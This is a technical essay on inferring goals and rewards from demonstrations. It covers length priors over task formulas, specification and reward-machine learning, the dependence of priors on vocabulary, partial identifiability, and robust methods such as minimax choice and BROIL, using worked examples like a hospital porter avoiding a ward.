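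Any particular long goal is therefore very improbable, but there are many long goals. Under this grammar, goals that mention more than three rooms together have 31% of the probability.

Suppose someone visits A and then C. This is the only way to achieve "A then C". Someone who wants "A and C" could equally well have gone to C first, if both orders take the same effort. Someone who wants "(A or B) then C" could equally well have started at B, if A and B are equally convenient. Multiplying prior by likelihood for these three goals alone gives the following probabilities.

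| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of one trip | After one day | After two identical days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 1/216 | 1 | 66% | 80% |
| A and C | 1/216 | 1/2 | 33% | 20% |
| (A or B) then C | 1/7,776 | 1/2 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The first two goals have the same length, so they get the same prior. The likelihood favors the one that left the person fewer options. But the grammar also generates "C and A", which means the same as "A and C". If the observer counts both, the unordered goal gets twice the prior and ties with "A then C" after one day.

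In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason this way. Their model combines places with "and", "or" and "then", penalizes long expressions, and assumes that agents prefer to satisfy a desire with the least effort. They showed 33 people 19 maps on which an agent visited one or more of three places, over one or two days. For each map, participants rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. On the map that resembles the example above, they favored "A then C", and more strongly after seeing the same trip twice.

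Across all the maps, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.92. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model that used the same language and length penalty but treated every desire that the trip satisfied as fitting equally well. Because every model included the penalty, the experiment is evidence for the likelihood but provides little evidence about the penalty. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also took the three desires for each map from their own model's top three, so participants couldn't propose a desire that the language can't express, such as "never C", which requires a word for "not".

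### Conditions that the demonstrations never test

If the language also includes "never", it has seven symbols, each with a probability of 1/7. A hospital porter collects samples from room A, takes them to room B, and never goes through ward C, where the patients have weak immune systems. "A then B" takes three symbols and "(A then B) and never C" takes six. Under this prior, the short formula is therefore 7³ = 343 times as probable as the right one.

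How quickly the porter's trips can close this gap depends on the building:

- If half of the equally short routes cross the ward, a porter who didn't care about it would avoid it only half the time. Each trip then doubles the odds in favor of the longer formula, which takes the lead after nine trips.
- If one route in ten crosses the ward, it takes 56 trips.
- If the ward was closed the whole time, both formulas predict the same behavior, and the odds stay at 343 to 1 however long the observer watches.

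In the last case, a robot that acts on the more probable formula may take a shortcut through the ward on the day it reopens.

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) use a length penalty of this kind and acknowledge the problem. They write that if a task involves avoiding a hazard that never appears in the workspace, "one cannot hope to learn this aspect of the task" without strong priors or other information.

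Their method describes tasks as finite automata. An automaton is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, and each event moves the agent along an arrow. The agent has done the task if it ends on an accepting node. The method looks for the automaton φ that minimizes

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ),

where the size is the length of the automaton's description, the surprise is minus the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, and θ is a weight. With θ = 1, this is the same as maximizing prior times likelihood, under a prior that falls exponentially with size.

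The experimenters used an 8×8 grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The agent has to reach a charger without touching lava, and if it gets wet it must dry off before charging. In one demonstration it slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. This detour would be surprising if the task were only "avoid lava and recharge", since a shorter path leads from the water to the charger. The algorithm therefore labels the shorter path a failure, looks for small automata consistent with that label, and repeats.

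Given the lava and charging rules and this one incomplete demonstration, the algorithm found a probable automaton that contained the drying rule in fewer than six rounds. Given no rules and two complete demonstrations, it found the drying rule and learned that touching lava means failure. The automata still differed from the true one in places the demonstrations didn't cover, and many of the alternatives had exactly the same score.

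A related approach infers a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards as the agent moves between its nodes. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, a 2025 paper, starts with a single node and adds one at a time until some machine fits the observed policy. This finds the smallest machine that fits, which has no node for a distinction that the observed behavior doesn't require. It would also leave out the porter's rule about the closed ward.

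### Formulas that rule out more

Some methods instead favor formulas that are hard to satisfy. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of grid. The robot started with the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava, and a human operator gave it five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. The candidates were 930 formulas from a grammar, all with equal prior probability.

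They scored each formula by how much more often the demonstrator satisfies it than someone who acts at random. Let p be the probability that random actions satisfy the formula. If all N demonstrations satisfy it, its score is

(1/p)ᴺ.

With five demonstrations, a formula that random actions satisfy half the time scores 2⁵ = 32, and one they satisfy one time in twenty scores 3.2 million. The formula's length does not affect its score. The winning formula was exactly the rule the operator intended, and the search had to calculate p for only 172 of the 930 candidates.

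Without a length limit, this score would select a formula that allows the five demonstrated paths and forbids everything else, which again copies the demonstrations. The grammar prevents this because none of its formulas can test more than four colors. The simplicity constraint is a fixed cap, not a gradual penalty, and the experimenters set the cap high enough to include the correct formula. A follow-up, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), makes the prior over formulas an explicit part of the problem.

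The same study gives a reason to prefer formulas to rewards when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. An agent with this reward behaved well in the original grid. When they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward went through the lava, because recharging sooner outweighed the lava penalty. A path through lava would violate a formula that forbids it, however soon the agent recharged.

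Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, build formulas from three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be done, or one subtask must come before another. Their prior includes each candidate clause of the first two kinds with a probability of 0.8, so it favors longer formulas. Their likelihood also favors longer formulas, because it doubles with every clause as long as the demonstration satisfies the whole formula. When they left out the doubling, the method tended to return simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that specified little of the task.

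Shah, Kamath and colleagues tested the method using 71 recorded demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, some of which had to be placed in a fixed order because they were stacked. Under a prior that arranges subtasks in separate chains, the method found the true formula every time. Under another, which gives more weight to long chains, it added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. That rule held in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, so it describes a real habit, but it wasn't part of the task. The researchers consider such extra rules harmless because they only restrict the robot, but this one would stop a robot from placing the spoon if the fork was unavailable.

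The doubling amounts to assuming that a demonstrator who didn't care about a clause would satisfy it half the time. But a porter who didn't care about avoiding the closed ward would still avoid it 100% of the time. The method would learn to avoid the ward if that clause was among the candidates, but it would also learn to avoid every other room that happened to be locked. The 2017 score uses the actual probability p, so adding an untested clause doesn't change a formula's score.

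In both of Shah and Kamath's tests, the experimenters knew the right formula. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) adds a test on a large-scale military exercise, where nobody knew the right formula. The inferred formulas agreed with an expert's judgments better than standard supervised learning did, but this agreement is weaker evidence about the underlying rules than a match with a known formula.

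### What counts as one symbol

The drying rule shows how much a designer's vocabulary can decide. With only the four tile colors and some logical words, the rule reads: always, if the robot is on yellow and was on blue earlier, then it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. In symbols, that is

always((yellow and earlier blue) implies ((not blue) since brown)),

which has ten symbols. If the language has a primitive for "dry", the same rule is

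always(yellow implies dry),

which has four.

Suppose the robot slides through water at the start of every demonstration, can't return to it, and always visits a drying tile before it charges. Then a rival rule, "visit brown at some point before yellow", fits the demonstrations just as well as the drying rule. It can be written as "always(yellow implies earlier brown)", which uses five symbols. The first language has ten symbols. If each symbol is equally probable, the rival is 10⁵ = 100,000 times as probable as the drying rule before any demonstration. Adding "dry" to the language makes eleven symbols, and the drying rule becomes 11 times as probable as its rival, even though the robot and its behavior haven't changed.

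If a robot starts out dry beside a charger, it charges at once under the drying rule but looks for a drying tile first under the rival. A single demonstration of a dry robot going straight to the charger would rule out the rival in either language. The vocabulary affects only the choice among rules that fit the demonstrations, and the same holds when the observer has to infer the planner along with the reward.

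A language that lacks "dry" can also define it once and reuse the definition. When the definition is shared across hundreds of goals that mention dryness, its length hardly matters, but an observer trying to infer a single goal has to count all of it.

Experimenters also shape the language in less visible ways. Before looking for automata, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues removed the blank tiles from their examples and merged repeated colors, which favors tasks that don't involve counting. After that, a rule such as "spend three steps on the drying tile" would be hard to find. Most of these methods also need someone to label the events, for example which tiles count as water. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) doesn't use such labels, so the distinctions have to come from the behavior.

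Recent methods leave much of the vocabulary to language models. *GRACE* (2025) has models write reward functions as code, compare them with expert demonstrations and revise them in an evolutionary search. Its reward code also fits demonstrations that the search didn't use. Even without a penalty on length, a language model acts as a kind of prior, because the search rarely considers programs that the model is unlikely to write.

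Jha and colleagues, whose method describes agents rather than rewards, instruct the model to keep its code short. They justify this with Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which an ideal predictor that favors short programs has a total error bounded by an amount that depends on the length of the shortest program for the true process. That is a good reason to favor short programs when predicting behavior, but not when choosing between the drying rule and a rival that makes the same predictions.

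### Goals that people invent

Designers can reply that human vocabularies aren't arbitrary. People have a word for "dry" because they often care whether something is dry. If so, a goal that is short in human terms is more likely to be somebody's goal than one that is short in a random language.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), in which Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked each participant to invent a scored game in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into programs in a formal language. Each program takes a record of a player's actions and returns a score.

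These goals are short if one counts rules. The 98 programs contain 249 setup conditions and gameplay rules, or about 2.5 each. But a single rule can take many symbols. The language has no word for "throw", so a program has to describe throwing a dodgeball as the player holding the ball, then the ball moving while the player isn't holding it, then the ball stopping. Without brackets, that takes 18 symbols, while "at the end, a watch is on a shelf" takes nine. If each symbol takes four bits, a length prior makes the watch goal 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, times as probable as the throw. Yet throwing was a common theme in the games. With "throw" as a primitive, "throw dodgeball" would take two symbols and would be more probable than the watch goal.

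People seem to build goals from shared parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the rules, ignoring which objects the rules referred to. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses. The most common one describes an object moving while nobody holds it, so a designer who looked at these games would have good reason to add "throw" to the language. But half of the 126 structures appeared only once, so any vocabulary chosen for the common goals would make many real goals look complicated.

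The vocabulary alone was a poor guide to what people want. Davidson and colleagues fitted a probabilistic grammar to the games and drew 6,144,000 programs from it. Only 11 passed a basic coherence check, which requires, for example, that every rule be used in the scoring or the ending. All 98 human games passed. The experimenters chose the check with human games in mind, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

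They did much better with a scoring function trained to tell the human games from corrupted copies. The function had no explicit length penalty but still gave its highest scores to simple throwing games. They suggest one reason is that a longer program has more places to go wrong. They then searched for high-scoring programs and asked 100 people to rate the results alongside real games. On a five-point scale of how human-like a game seemed, real games averaged 2.81. Generated games of a type that some participant had also invented averaged 2.67, not significantly different from real games, and other generated games averaged 2.12.

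Part of this success came from knowledge about the physical world. The language can express stacking balls as easily as stacking blocks, but no participant invented a game of stacking balls. The scoring function therefore checks whether players had ever met the conditions a game requires. At some point in their recorded play, players had achieved every part of 76% of the games generated with this check, compared with 29% of those generated without it.

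There is also some evidence that the approach extends to new goals. When Davidson and colleagues trained the scoring function on 78 games, it gave the other 20 an average score of 36.55, compared with 36.58 for the training games. But they had developed the language while translating all 98 games, adding elements whenever a game required them, and had left out a few games that were unclear or too complex. They also doubt that a goal like doing well in school has an obvious translation.

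These results support part of the reply. Human goals reuse concepts, and a prior trained on examples can learn this pattern. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for inferring goals from behavior, but didn't test this. A direct test would compare a human vocabulary with an arbitrary one of the same size by counting how often an observer using each one correctly infers a goal known to the experimenters. None of the five main studies above made that comparison.

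A human vocabulary could even help with the porter's closed ward, if a word's meaning includes the condition. Hospital staff may use "deliver" to mean carrying something to its destination without entering restricted wards. In a language with that word, "deliver to B" is short and correct. But if "deliver" only means carrying something to its destination, the wrong goal is equally short, and the porter's trips fit both goals.

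## Acting without choosing among the rewards that fit

Most of the methods described so far select one reward and act on it. The alternative is to keep the whole feasible set and look for an action that does acceptably well under every reward in it. For example, the porter's trips while ward C was closed can't show whether the porter would avoid the ward when it is open. A robot that takes over the deliveries may not need to know. If a route around the ward adds only a few steps, the robot can take it and do acceptably well whether or not the porter would have avoided the ward.

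### When the ambiguity does no harm

Sometimes any reward that fits will do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition exactly. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R produces, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as a policy for a machine. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

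f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A choice among rewards in the same shaping class meets this condition as long as the discount factor stays the same. The condition also often holds when the machine will work in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the demonstrator makes the kind of mistakes the observer assumes, the demonstrator's behavior determines how all policies rank in that environment.

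A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals which policies are optimal only if they take every optimal action at least some of the time. The corridor demonstrator who always goes right may not do this, since someone who merely dislikes the west end is indifferent in states 3, 4 and 5. A machine that wrongly infers this dislike could move between states 3 and 4 forever, which would not help a person who wants the east end.

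The condition usually fails once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues trace this to rewards that depend on where an action leads. In the corridor, stepping right from state 3 leads to state 4 half the time and to state 1 the other half. Adding 1,000 to the reward for landing in state 4 and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for landing in state 1 leaves the average unchanged, so behavior stays the same. If the floor then dries slightly and the step succeeds 51% of the time, the two amounts average +20 per attempt, twice what staying at the east end forever is worth. Skalse and Abate note that this particular problem disappears if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action.

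The condition can also fail without a change of environment. Behavioral research suggests that people weight a reward t steps away by something like 1/(1 + kt), not by γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. On the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. For people who discount this way, behavior generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

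### The smallest worst-case loss

This condition gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much could go wrong. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. For example, a preference for one trajectory over another rules out rewards that give the preferred one a lower return. The feasible set F now contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint, whether from a demonstration or a comparison.

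The intended use, which they call the application, consists of a set of options and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing option x if r is the true reward. When the options are policies, the loss is a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best. Lazzati and Metelli choose the option whose largest loss is smallest, which is known as the minimax choice. The loss that remains is

min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).

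They call this number the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that application. It can be zero even when the feasible set is large. If a machine only has to repeat the demonstration in the corridor, always going right is optimal under every reward that fits, so the uninformativeness is zero. An observer who picked a single reward from the same set might pick the zero reward, which gives the machine no reason to go right.

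Suppose the machine moves to a new building, and the observer has narrowed the candidates to "likes the east end" and "dislikes the west end". There are three routes. The west route is the quickest way to the east end but passes through the west end. The middle route avoids both ends. The long route stays away from the west end but reaches the east end late.

| Route | Loss if the person likes the east end | Loss if the person dislikes the west end | Largest loss |
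|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A machine that uses the original corridor's sparse reward, which favors the east end, takes the west route and risks a loss of 1. The minimax choice, which minimizes the worst-case loss, is the long route, which risks 0.3. No route is best under both candidates, so the ambiguity can do harm, but the machine can keep the harm small. If it may choose at random, it can reduce its expected loss to about 0.23 under either candidate by taking the west route with probability 3/13 and the long route otherwise.

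### A robust reward that doesn't fit

Lazzati and Metelli show that when the machine needs a reward and not just a route, the best reward to give it may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one candidate assigns 1, 0 and 0.5 to three actions, and the other assigns 0, 1 and 0.5. A machine that maximizes the wrong candidate loses 1, while one that takes the third action loses 0.5 whichever candidate is right. To make the machine take the third action, the designer has to give it a reward under which that action is best. The third action isn't best under either candidate, and no weighted average of the two makes it the only best action.

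Such a reward is a good one to give the machine even though it describes the person incorrectly, since the observer already knows that it doesn't fit the data. Minimax choice is therefore meant only to limit the harm from not knowing the intended reward, rather than to find it.

### Comparing two policies

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more someone values one policy than another. Across the rewards in the feasible set, this difference ranges from m to M. The minimax estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is (M − m)/2. Rob-ReL finds m and M by alternately adjusting the reward and the penalties for violating the constraints.

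They proved that, with enough data, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen amount. The proof requires that at least one reward satisfy every constraint with some margin, so the observer cannot assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and must allow for at least a small shortfall.

In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. These objects lay along a three-lane road, and the task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL received one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories, along with the exact policies and transition probabilities. This information was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary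 reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by about 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback weren't enough to determine which policy Alice preferred. An observer who had inferred a single reward would have gotten a definite answer, with no sign that the feedback left the question open.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

When too much is at stake, the observer can collect more evidence, and the most useful evidence may come from a different environment. Suppose a person in state 3 can either stay there for good or take a gamble that moves them permanently to state 1 or state 5, with equal probability. Someone who likes the east end takes the gamble, while someone who dislikes the west end stays. Observing this choice once separates the two candidate rewards, which repeated trips along the original corridor might never do.

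Amin and Singh turned this idea into a general method for rewards that depend only on the state. The experimenter can set every transition probability, and the agent plans perfectly. The method begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. In each experiment, the experimenter pairs up the remaining states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying and switching. A similar tournament finds the worst state. For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. At the α that makes the agent indifferent,

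R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.

The experimenter finds this α by bisection, for all states at once. With d states and an allowed error of ε, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε). In the five-state corridor, the experimenter needs three experiments to find the best state, at most three more to find the worst, and another seven to determine the rewards of the remaining states to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best.

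Even this method can't determine the reward's units or zero point, or rule out the possibility that the person wants nothing. It also requires the person to plan perfectly, so it can't help an observer who doesn't know how the person plans.

Real experimenters can rarely set every transition probability, so Amin and Singh also tested a version where they could only add walls to a 10×10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Their greedy method used random samples to approximate the search for the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest part of the remaining feasible set. They measured the largest error in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

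With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so it can hide the difference between a square worth 1 and a square worth nothing, while an error of 0.27 is too small to do so.

Amin and Singh still needed a rule for choosing one of the remaining rewards, and used the margin and L1 penalty from Ng and Russell's program. The L1 penalty suited the test because only six squares in a hundred had a reward. But the results were similar with a much weaker penalty, so most of the improvement came from the additional mazes.

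### When the worst case is a poor guide

A large feasible set can make minimax choice far too cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the examples of a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava and a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

A single far-fetched candidate can also leave every route tied under the minimax rule. Suppose a blue carpet lies on the long route and nowhere else. The demonstrations in the old corridor are consistent with someone who likes the east end and hates blue carpets. If this person would lose 1 on the long route, all three routes have a worst-case loss of 1. Few people would take this candidate as seriously as the other two, since it requires an extra dislike that nobody has observed. But the minimax rule does not weight candidates by plausibility, so it makes no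 use of any knowledge that people's goals tend to be simple.

The rule also depends on units that behavior doesn't reveal. If the person who likes the east end cares four times as much about it, the largest possible loss is 1.2 on the long route and still 1 on the west route, so the minimax choice changes. Lazzati and Metelli require every reward to lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the scale by convention.

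### Combining a prior with caution

An observer can add knowledge about simplicity as another constraint. Allowing only one nonzero entry rules out the person who hates blue carpets, and the long route again has a worst-case loss of 0.3. But as Lazzati and Metelli point out, a stricter assumption lowers the error the observer can calculate while adding an unknown error if the assumption is wrong. If the person does hate blue carpets, the true loss is 1, but the calculation still gives 0.3.

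A prior can discount unlikely candidates without excluding them. Brown and colleagues combine one with a cautious rule in a method called BROIL. It starts with a probability distribution over rewards and, in terms of losses, minimizes

w · (average loss) + (1 − w) · (average loss in the worst cases),

where the worst cases might be the worst 5%. With w = 1 the machine considers only the average, and with w = 0 only the worst cases.

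In the new building, a sparsity prior gives "likes the east end" and "dislikes the west end" equal probability, because each reward has one nonzero entry. If the demonstrator breaks ties by tossing a coin, always going right is eight times as likely under "likes the east end", so the probabilities become 8/9 for that reward and 1/9 for the other.

| Route | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 5% |
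|---|---|---|
| West | 0.11 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.89 | 1 |
| Long | 0.27 | 0.3 |

The west route is best on average, and the long route is best in the worst cases. The combined rule selects the long route unless w is above about 0.82. If the observer also assigns a probability of 1% to the person who hates blue carpets, the long route's loss in the worst 5% rises only to 0.44, so this candidate no longer makes the three routes tie.

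Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory machine whose parts are expensive to replace, using a prior over costs and no demonstrations. The policy with the lowest average cost never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the last of four stages of wear, and sometimes in the two stages before.

BROIL also received one demonstration in a grid that stayed on white squares and avoided red ones. From squares the demonstrator never visited, the shortest way out crossed red. The policy optimized for the average reward took that route. A policy that measured losses relative to the demonstrator and considered only the worst 5% avoided red completely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up, explains that such a policy can imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and try to do better where it is not.

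In the grid, BROIL outperformed both a maximum-entropy method and a purely worst-case one. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL used, so the test doesn't show how well BROIL would serve a person whose reward the sample missed. Neither experiment used a prior that favors simple rewards.

Such a prior can undo the caution. For the porter, the length prior made the formula without the ward 343 times as probable as the one with it, so the longer formula has a probability of about 0.3%. Suppose taking the detour loses 0.3 if the ward doesn't matter, and crossing the ward loses 1 if it does. Crossing then has an average loss of 0.003 overall and only 0.06 over the worst 5% of cases, so the robot crosses whatever the value of w. Even a robot that considers only the worst 5% takes the detour only if the designer sets the loss from harming patients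 above about 5, or 17 times the loss from the detour.
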